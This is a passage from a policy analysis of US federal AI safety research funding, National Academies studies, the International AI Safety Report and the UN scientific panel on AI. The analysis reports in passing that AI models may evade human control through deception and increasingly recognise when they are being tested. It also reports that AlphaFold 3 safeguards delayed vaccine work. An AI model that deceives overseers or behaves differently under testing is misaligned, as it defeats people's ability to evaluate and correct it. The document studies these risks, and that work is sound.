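- In September 2025, a White House memo put AI and quantum computing at the top of research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).
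- In May 2026, officials described current AI research in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual budget report to Congress.
- In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) named AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for American dominance on the battlefield, alongside undersea and space technology.

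The May 2026 report is the closest thing to a current list of what federal AI research covers. Its section on AI replaces "safety and security", from the old chapter title, with "security and resilience". The report includes work on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, defences against AI-driven cyberattacks, and protection against tampering with models. It reserves the word "safety" for other fields, and its section on robots usually refers to "physical safety".

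| Topic | 2016 plan | 2019 update | 2023 update | May 2026 budget report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining or interpreting systems | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes |
| Confining systems and learning human values | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-modifying systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existential risk, by name | No | No | Yes | No |
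| Controlling and steering systems | As part of long-term safety | As part of long-term safety | No | Yes |

The table covers only the safety chapters of the three plans and the AI section of the budget report. Word counts can mislead, as the last row shows. Research on controlling and steering AI overlaps a good deal with the 2016 agenda, although officials in 2026 did not describe the danger that prompted that agenda.

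### Where the money went

In 2023 NSF launched a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which offered about $20 million in directed funding for research on making machine-learning systems reliably safe. Some of the money came from philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy. The call for proposals went out before the May 2023 update to the federal plan, so the update cannot have prompted it. The earlier plans may have helped, but an outside donor's offer to share the cost is at least as likely an explanation.

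The federal AI research budget was more than a hundred times larger. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Science and Technology Council's 2026 budget report and cover only programmes whose main subject is AI.

| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| Pentagon, except DARPA | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
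| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Energy Department, except its nuclear weapons agency | 291.6 | 401.1 | 313.3 |
| NIH | 290.3 | 289.2 | 171.9 |
| NIST, which houses CAISI | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| All agencies | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |

If NSF had spent the whole $20 million in 2024, it would have been 0.9 per cent of that year's total, and the federal part would have been smaller still. Five per cent of the total, the share that Congress reserved for ethical, legal and social research on the genome, would have been about $112 million. The 0.9 per cent excludes other federal spending on safety, which includes some of the IARPA and DARPA work on attacks and probably some ordinary NSF grants. These agency tables do not list the programme separately, so they do not show whether NSF continued, enlarged or replaced it.

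The 2026 column contains the president's requests, which Congress does not have to follow. He asked for 22 per cent less for AI research than the 2025 estimate, a smaller cut than the 33 per cent he proposed for computing research as a whole. At NSF, he proposed cutting AI research by a quarter and all computing research by more than half. Nobody can tell from these totals whether safety-relevant research would have shrunk too.

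The officials also wrote that the 2026 request supported the priorities of the AI Action Plan. The president sent that request to Congress on 2 May 2025, almost three months before the Action Plan came out, so the plan cannot have caused the request, though the two may well reflect the same views. The 2027 budget is the first that the plan could have shaped from the start. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, told lawmakers in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027. The $5 billion in the headline was for using AI in science, not for studying whether AI is safe.

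### What a missing figure prevents

Without a reported total for AI safety research, nobody can check the projects behind it, as GAO did for nanotechnology spending. Nobody can tell whether safety spending rose after 2016, or how its growth compared with that of AI research in general. Congress would also struggle to reserve a share of the budget for safety, because it would not know the current share or what work agencies would count as safety research.

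One reason not to publish a figure for AI safety research is that it is hard to separate from other work. A study of how a language model stores facts may help people detect deception and also help a company build a better model. Agencies might also mislabel projects, as they did for nanotechnology, and an inflated figure could be worse than none if it reassured Congress. But the same difficulty applies to other subjects, and officials still report figures for those. The 2026 report gives separate totals for cybersecurity and privacy ($833.8 million in 2025), robotics and ten other areas.

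### Did the plans give safety a lasting place?

The argument that the plans shaped research rests on how long safety has stayed on the federal agenda. Three administrations from both parties published a safety chapter under the same title. When the first Trump administration invited criticism of the 2016 plan, no respondent wanted that chapter removed. The second Trump administration discarded much of Biden's AI policy, yet it asked for research on interpretability and control, and both subjects were in the budget report ten months later. A programme manager who wants to fund such work can cite an official priority. The White House has also had some continuity, since Kratsios, who signed the 2019 update, now runs OSTP.

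The opposing view is that officials listed safety in the plans without funding it. None of the three plans gave the subject a budget, and Kratsios wrote in his 2019 letter that the plan "does not define specific research agendas" for agencies. Agencies could therefore agree with the whole safety chapter without changing anything they did. The 2019 plan still listed the long-term research described in 2016 but attached no programme to it, and the 2023 plan no longer listed it. The only programme devoted to safety that NSF is known to have started in these years was small and needed private money.

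The funding better supports the second view, and the wording better supports the first. But the wording has changed more than the repeated chapter title suggests. Officials kept the engineering problems, especially attacks, through every change of government. They treated extreme risks much less consistently, describing them in detail in 2016, naming them bluntly in 2023 and leaving them out of the budget report in 2026. Interpretability and control research may still help with extreme risks, whatever officials call them, but that depends on how much of it agencies fund.

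Federal officials already review their twelve budget categories from time to time, and they have a second table for AI work that falls mainly under other headings. Without writing another plan, they could add a similar table for safety research, with a strict definition and a public list of the projects. Congress could then see which risks were getting money, though the table would not settle which ones deserve it.

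## What the US government has asked the National Academies about AI

Federal officials wrote the AI research plans themselves, but the government often asks the National Academies for an outside judgement on a technology's risks, as it did for nanotechnology. It has asked them fairly little about AI. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists three recent studies, on work, the life sciences and cybersecurity. The table adds a fourth, on machine learning in systems where a malfunction can hurt people.

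| Study | Who asked | Who paid | Question | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* | Congress | National Science Foundation | How AI affects American workers now and may affect them later | 2025 |
| *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* | President Biden | Defense Department, with the National Academy of Sciences | How AI could raise or lower biological risks | March 2025 |
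| *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* | – | – | What research engineers need before they rely on machine learning in cars, power grids and surgical robots | October 2025 |
| *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* | The Academies themselves | A private family fund | Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more | June 2026 |

No government ordered or paid for the cybersecurity study, so it is not strictly a government evidence review. This section includes it because it covers a risk the government might have asked about, and because the Academies produced it in a new and faster way.

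The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) deals with parts that fail, such as software in a car that misreads the road. It warns that existing ways of managing risk may not be enough when people's safety depends partly on a learned model. Of the four studies, the life-sciences study has the best-documented history.

### A question in an executive order

Biden asked for the life-sciences study in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Defense had 120 days to sign a contract with the Academies. The study had four parts:

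- how AI could make biological threats worse, "including risks from generative AI models trained on biological data"
- the security implications of training such models on data the government holds or pays for, especially data on pathogens
- how AI can reduce biosecurity risks
- anything else about AI and synthetic biology that the Secretary thought appropriate

The National Academies copied the first three parts into the statement of task almost word for word and left out the open-ended fourth. They also narrowed the study to concentrate on transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic.

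The committee then narrowed the question further. The introduction to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) limits the study to tools that learn from biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and excludes general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Neither the order nor the published task required this limit, and the word "including" in the order suggests that Biden's officials had other models in mind too. The committee widened its task in one respect by also considering threats that would stay local.

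Leaving out chatbots was defensible. In the same section of the order, Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate, within 180 days, how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to consult private AI laboratories. In October 2024 he also told the AI Safety Institute to test general models for this danger. But neither assignment called for an independent panel to list missing research.

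The sponsors also had some say in the study. The committee and staff thanked the Defense Department for its "guidance in forming the scope for the study". At a public briefing in June 2024, officials from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the White House science office asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks.

### The committee and its evidence

The committee's twelve members included people who build or use biological tools and people who study their misuse. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist who had chaired an earlier Academies committee on biodefence, led the committee with Lynda Stuart of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Other members came from Johns Hopkins, Columbia, a federal genome laboratory, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Another member, Regina Barzilay, resigned in October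 2024.

Members read the published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. The National Academies thanked 21 speakers, including John Jumper and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on proteins, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Another speaker, the vaccine researcher Jason McLellan, described how safeguards can delay research. Experts trying to design an mpox vaccine had waited several weeks for access to AlphaFold 3 because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses.

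The committee saw no classified information and wrote that its report was not a threat assessment. It judged what the tools could do, not who might want to use them, so it did not estimate how likely an attack is. That was a sensible limit for an unclassified study.

### What the tools could and could not do

The committee found that AI helped most when scientists were thinking of ideas and designing things, and much less when they had to make and test them. Its findings differed with the difficulty of the task:

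- Existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, but the harm would probably stay local.
- Tools might predict a few specific features that make an existing pathogen more harmful, but they lacked the data to do much more.
- No available tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

Physical production remained a large obstacle in every case that could lead to an epidemic.

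The committee did not expect these findings to last, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy. The Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute would watch for particular kinds of biological data, because a model usually needs a large, well-organised dataset to gain a new ability. If such a dataset appeared, officials would test whether models trained on it had gained that ability. If they had, officials would assess the risk and consider how to reduce it.

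The 2025 committee improved on the 2006 study of molecular manufacturing by listing the developments that should make a government reassess the issue.

### Seven recommendations, one about watching for danger

The if-then strategy is one of seven recommendations in the report's summary. Under the other six, agencies would invest in research on infectious diseases, vaccines and treatments, an emergency partnership with industry, and better biological data and tools. Much of this work would protect people from disease, but it is not mainly meant to find out whether AI tools cause harm.

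The clearest request for safety-relevant research concerns the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against lists of dangerous sequences. The committee thought AI might make those checks less reliable and might also help improve them. It wrote that the subject needed more research, but called this a "conclusion" rather than a recommendation and addressed it to no agency in particular.

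The committee's recommendations are also in tension. It treated large biological datasets as the best early warning of dangerous abilities, yet it urged federal funders to build more of them, along with the advanced tools that learn from them. These positions can be reconciled, since vaccine designers need the same data and the committee suggested weighing risks and benefits. But an agency that followed the advice on data and ignored the advice on monitoring could leave the country worse protected.

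### After the order was gone

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The study still went ahead because the Pentagon had already contracted for it. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced its release on 14 March. The National Academies' *Congressional Briefings* (2025) lists three online briefings on the study between March and May. The Academies have since disbanded the committee.

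The order named five officials to receive the study, including the president's national security adviser, but did not require them to reply. The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute and one other body to run the if-then strategy. The institute became CAISI three months after the study was published, but it still tests whether AI models can help with biological weapons and could adopt the strategy.

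Some later federal policies resemble the committee's other recommendations, but it is hard to credit the committee for them. For example, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a project to build an AI platform for scientific discovery, will gather large research datasets. The White House's AI Action Plan and a congressional commission on biotechnology had also called for such datasets, Hujber reported for SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy.

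The government has done more on DNA screening. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NIST will write the standards and tests. The policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the Academies' study in its account. The Biden administration had already published a screening framework in April 2024, before the committee met.

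There is even less sign that the study affected funding. The committee named no sum, so there is no target like the British academies' £5–6 million a year to compare spending with. It urged five funders by name to pay for biological data and tools. Seven weeks after publication, the president proposed cutting AI research funding at four of them (NIH, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department) by about a fifth to two-fifths. The figures cover all AI research, not only biology, but they suggest that the committee had little influence on the White House's budget.

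### How quickly the findings aged

The committee finished hearing public evidence in October 2024. Before the end of 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. King, Driscoll and colleagues report in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Brian Hie, the paper's senior author, had written the committee's background paper on AI models. Even with his advice, the committee's most reassuring finding looked dated within a year.

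The finding was arguably still correct, because the researchers started from a known virus and it is debatable whether they designed a completely new one. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), they also kept human viruses out of the model's training data. The work does not show that AI can design a virus that would cause an epidemic in people. But an official who remembered only that no tool could design a virus would by then have been badly out of date.

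The committee's finding about toxins held up better. It had warned that AI-designed molecules might escape the checks on DNA orders. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), researchers showed in late 2025 that most commercial screening programs failed to detect redesigned versions of dangerous proteins.

The commission also reported evidence about the models the committee had excluded. In controlled trials, people with a modest scientific background wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use an advanced general-purpose model, and the results shifted within months as new models came out. Having a better plan is far from having a weapon, and the committee's point about physical production still applies. But a reader in 2026 who wanted to know whether AI made biological attacks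 easier would have found almost nothing about these models in the government's main commissioned study.

The report's statements about what tools could not do were out of date after about a year. Its point about production has remained valid longer, though the committee expected automated laboratories to weaken it. The if-then strategy is still almost entirely current because it makes no forecast, but it only works if someone keeps monitoring, which the committee cannot do now that it has disbanded.

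### Three authors in place of twelve

More than 16 months passed between Biden's order and a published study. For cybersecurity, the Academies used a shorter format, the rapid expert consultation, in which a few specialists write about a narrow subject. A gift from the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund pays for a standing programme of these consultations, so the Academies did not have to wait for an agency to commission one.

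*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) has three authors: Nadya Bliss, who works on national security at Arizona State University; Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer; and Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The National Academies thanked five outside experts for their advice, including people from Google and Texas's cyber command, and also thanked five reviewers. The authors discussed the paper with an Academies forum in spring 2026, and the Academies published it on 24 June. By comparison, the life-sciences study came out more than five months after its last public meeting.

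According to the paper, AI will probably help attackers first, because it can shorten the work of finding and exploiting a flaw while defenders still have to coordinate repairs across many systems. Defenders might gain the advantage later with enough investment. The paper also notes that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers, so nobody can track how fast the danger is growing. It identified this clear research need in far less time than a full committee would have taken.

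The speed has drawbacks. The task set by the National Academies ruled out "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice", so the publication contains no recommendation that Congress could later ask an agency about. Three authors also have a narrower range of expertise than twelve, and because they speak for themselves, officials who dislike the message can treat it as three people's opinion. The Academies' conflict-of-interest rules for consensus committees may not apply to them.

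The authors also had to leave out AI's effects on privacy, the reliability of information, the tracing of attacks and cryptography. They wrote that some of these might need separate study.

In practice, the ban on recommendations is looser than it sounds. The authors wrote that the general level of cybersecurity "must rise", and they discussed limits on access to the strongest models and on hardware exports. Readers can easily see what the authors want, but not which agency should pay for it, which is the kind of advice most likely to change how research money is spent.

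### Risks that no study covers

Biden's order defined the most powerful general-purpose models partly by the dangers they might pose. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, highlighted three of these dangers: such models might help non-experts get weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The Academies' biology study dealt with part of the weapons danger but left out the models that the definition describes. The privately funded consultation dealt with cyberattacks. The government does not appear to have commissioned any Academies study of loss of control.

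The US government does not appear to have commissioned a National Academies study on loss of control of AI, or on AI systems that automate AI research. If AI does more of the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for people to check each new system. AI companies have written policies about both dangers. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers loss of control, and in June Anthropic proposed that governments address both loss of control and automated research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

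Congress has used the annual defence authorisation acts to create AI panels and order studies. The act for fiscal 2019 set up the National Security Commission on AI, and the act for fiscal 2021 ordered the Academies' study of work. A later Senate bill came closer to addressing loss of control. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, it would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon by April 2026. Congress then ordered a similar body, called the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the act for fiscal 2026. The Senate's committee would have consisted of senior defence officials, such as the deputy secretary and the vice chiefs of the armed services. Such officials can plan how the military should respond to very capable AI, but they are unlikely to tell civilian funders which safety research is missing.

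### Do other bodies fill the gap?

Officials could reply that they don't need the Academies for this because others already cover these risks. The National Security Commission on AI devoted a chapter of its final report to the reliability of AI systems. The government's National AI Advisory Committee listed the "circumvention of safety measures" among possible threats in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), and it heard two panels of experts on 5 March 2024 before issuing *AI Safety* (2024). CAISI tests models, and the International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on loss of control for many governments.

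These bodies have continued to consider the subject, but their jobs differed. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI worried that leaders would not adopt systems that behaved unpredictably, a similar concern to one raised at the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop. The advisory committee based its 2024 findings on a day of expert panels and written submissions. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful, but the National Science Foundation cannot use it to decide which research to fund.

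The Academies' rules are a better defence. The Academies avoid subjects without enough evidence, and much of the evidence on automated AI research is held inside a few companies. A 16-month study could also be out of date when it appeared. But the Academies have written about AI and cybersecurity despite thin evidence, and nobody can yet measure the main quantities in that field. The if-then method also seems well suited to automated AI research. A panel could name in advance the signs that should prompt action, such as the share of a laboratory's research that its models lead without close supervision.

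The missing step may be a sponsor. In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued for a temporary committee drawn from both houses of Congress. Its article, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), calls the potential threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively". The committee would not be an evidence review, but if Congress gave it subpoena power, it could demand company records that the Academies can only request, and it could commission the study that no agency has asked for.

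## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations (UN) Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have already reviewed the evidence on loss of control. The Safety Report, which has had two full editions so far, surveys what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage them. The UN set up its panel of 40 experts in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Governments created both, but neither has research money to award.

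### Advisers without a veto

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, most of them from universities and research institutes. They sent early drafts to specialists, then a full draft to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, and to senior researchers such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the full draft, as did 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

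The government nominees gave only technical feedback. Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so nominees could object to a sentence but not remove it. But no government has agreed to anything in the text, so ministers can ignore it without breaking a promise.

The UK government said that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the first edition. That is probably true of the wording, but it is too strong if it also covers how the work was organised. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the second edition, and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, supplied the rest. The British state owns the copyright. Nothing suggests that officials changed any findings, but the people who run a review can affect its timetable and its choice of reviewers.

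### The governments behind each edition

The first edition was based on an agreement among the 30 nations at Bletchley. For the second, 29 countries nominated advisers, as did the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 countries include Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States, which had signed the Bletchley declaration.

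Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and MIT still helped write the second edition, and several of the largest American AI companies reviewed it. But the officials who run US research agencies have less reason to act on a list of research gaps if nobody nominated by their government advised on it.

### A shorter list of risks

Besides the risks that remain in the second edition, the first covered others such as bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For the second, the writers limited themselves to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. They kept eight, in three groups:

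- **Malicious use:** fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices

Both editions cover general-purpose AI, so they do not review narrower systems such as programs that score loan applicants. But the second edition defines general-purpose AI fairly broadly and includes the protein tool AlphaFold 3, because people can adapt it to many tasks. The National Academies committee on biology had covered such tools but not chatbots, whereas Bengio and colleagues covered both.

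The International AI Safety Report gave several reasons for narrowing its list of risks: the Bletchley declaration had emphasised risks at the frontier, careful analysis is most useful where knowledge is thinnest, and the report was meant to complement the work of the UN panel, which was about to cover AI's broader effects. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he did not say who had asked for it.

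These reasons explain the general direction better than the exact list. The report kept AI's effect on jobs but dropped its effect on the environment, although both grow as companies build and sell more powerful systems. Concentration of power also has no section of its own, even though an Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the edition reviewed it. The report may have dropped bias partly because researchers already understand it fairly well. That would be a sensible reason to leave it out of a review of uncertain risks, but a funder could easily mistake the omission for a judgement that bias matters less.

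### Evidence gaps, risk by risk

For each risk, Bengio and colleagues describe what researchers still don't know. The table gives the main uncertainty they report in each case.

| Risk | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | How often it happens and how much harm it does, especially extortion, sabotage and sexual images of children in schools |
| Manipulation | How well it works outside laboratories, and what will determine how far it spreads |
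| Cyberattacks | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | How far the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops people |
| Unreliable systems | How to reduce failures enough for high-stakes uses |
| Loss of control | Whether tests miss dangerous abilities, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them |
| Jobs | How many jobs AI will destroy and how many it will create |
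| Human autonomy | Whether early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking will hold up |

For all eight, tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be afterwards. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evaluation gap".

The evidence on manipulation is uneven. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 points after they talked to another person. Another study, of nearly 77,000 people, found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive. But only about 1 per cent of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading comes from AI. People who want to mislead the public may find it harder to get an audience than to write the message, and laboratory experiments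 don't test this because they provide the audience. More experiments of the same kind would therefore add little. Researchers need data from real platforms, which mostly belong to companies.

Figures on fake content are missing for a different reason. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment. A regular population survey would help a good deal and would not require any new science.

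A programme manager could turn either gap into a call for proposals, but Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't ask any particular funder to act. In 2004, the British academies had at least told their government what the missing research on nanoparticles would cost.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wanted above all to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Officials who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt rules that do nothing or cause harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may already have happened.

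Companies faced a version of this problem in 2025, when several tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They had no proof of danger, so they released the models, but with extra safeguards as a precaution. Such safeguards have drawbacks, as vaccine designers found with AlphaFold 3.

The dilemma is real, but governments are partly responsible for it, because funding more research can produce evidence sooner. Britain, for example, knew little about the harm from nanoparticles partly because its government paid for so few studies. Funding cannot speed up all research. Economists will have to wait years to see how AI affects careers, and researchers who need a company's internal records need access more than a grant. But when evidence is missing only because nobody has paid for the work, a government that waits for it is making a choice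 about funding as well as regulation.

Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act, as the National Academies' biology committee proposed. Companies have begun to do something similar, and in 2025, 12 of them published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. Most such commitments are voluntary, and the UN panel later pointed out that developers set the thresholds themselves and outsiders have no standard way to check them.

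A sceptic could object that the dilemma can justify almost any rule, because there is always little evidence for harms that people have only imagined. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this objection by counting the harm that bad rules can do. The UN panel borrowed the dilemma in July 2026 but gave a less balanced account of it, warning that conclusive evidence might come too late without mentioning that early rules can do harm.

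### How governments designed the UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025 in a resolution adopted without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel must produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus short "thematic briefs" whenever it thinks them necessary. It can be "policy-relevant" but may not prescribe policy. It presents each report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments and others.

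Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives an account by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. His side wanted governments to provide some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to limit UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money, to a supporting role.

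The resolution was a compromise. The Secretary-General chooses 40 people through an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No government approves the panel's reports. But negotiators could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work, so they left out the rules of procedure. Governments also kept the power to decide, through a review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. That session begins in September 2027. If the panel annoys many governments before then, its mandate might be harder to renew.

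Governments also excluded military uses of AI, and the exclusion widened over successive drafts. In the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June, the word "non-military" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The draft of 24 June limited the resolution itself to non-military AI. By 17 July the draft also applied the limit to the panel's activities, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The drafts do not show which governments wanted the change.

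The panel has kept to the limit, leaving out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. It can therefore discuss a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference also kept weapons off their agenda, but they chose to, whereas governments imposed the exclusion on the UN panel.

### The forty members

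Secretary-General António Guterres selected the 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that the General Assembly approved the members overwhelmingly in February 2026, over strong American objections. A US official said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

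Two Americans sit on the panel anyway, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder. The resolution allows at most two members per nationality, and China also has two. The panel is balanced mainly by nationality rather than by where members work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis as all working at American universities. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

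Oweke doubts that governments have kept industry out, because four members work mainly for large US technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. The National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules would probably have kept them off a similar study. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government.

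The General Assembly requires candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their declarations up to date, but its resolution does not disqualify anyone who has a conflict. The panel probably needs some members who know how companies build AI systems. Four insiders cannot outvote the other 36 members, but they can have more influence than their share of the votes on questions where outsiders lack information.

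### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. To write it, the members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They produced their findings in seven domains, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
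- science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned mainly that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The panel wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that the test data government experts receive is mostly what developers choose to share. It also covered problems that get little attention in debates about extreme risk. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

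The panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains in individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemistry and biology
- AI's use of energy, water and other resources
- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether the existing rules and voluntary codes work
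- how its effects on individuals add up across a society

Jobs and biological misuse are also on the Safety Report's list of uncertainties. Loss of control is missing from the UN list, although the panel discussed it prominently elsewhere in its report. The UN list's seven areas were only examples, but an official who treated them as a research agenda would overlook loss of control.

Agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report several times, including for the evidence dilemma.

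### Did the panel explain its choice of risks?

A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly, without explaining why (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They argued that readers could not tell whether the panel had ranked the risks by importance or simply reflected its own membership, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

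The panel wrote that it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without saying how it chose them. The Safety Report explains its selection better, giving a criterion and naming some of what it dropped.

The claim about thin coverage is less convincing. Five of the panel's seven domains deal mainly with the economy, social uses, rights, culture or governance, and the panel wrote at length about neglected languages and about deepfakes that target women. The publicity puts more emphasis on danger. The panel's web page describes its central warning as the failure of safeguards to keep pace, and a Reuters story, which The Express Tribune published as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), led with catastrophic harm.

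The criticism still matters for the Safety Report, which narrowed its list partly because the UN panel would cover the broader effects. If the UN panel covers a subject lightly, it may get little attention from either group. Copyright may be the clearest example. The Safety Report dropped it in 2026, and Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the UN panel, says the panel mentioned copyright claims only as an obstacle to building AI capacity.

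Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel, whose task was to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, published a single text that members broadly supported and did not say who disagreed about what. They further objected that the panel warned that developers often assess their own systems, then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel could hardly avoid this, since developers hold much of the data, but it could have marked which claims depended on them. The panel had named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions.

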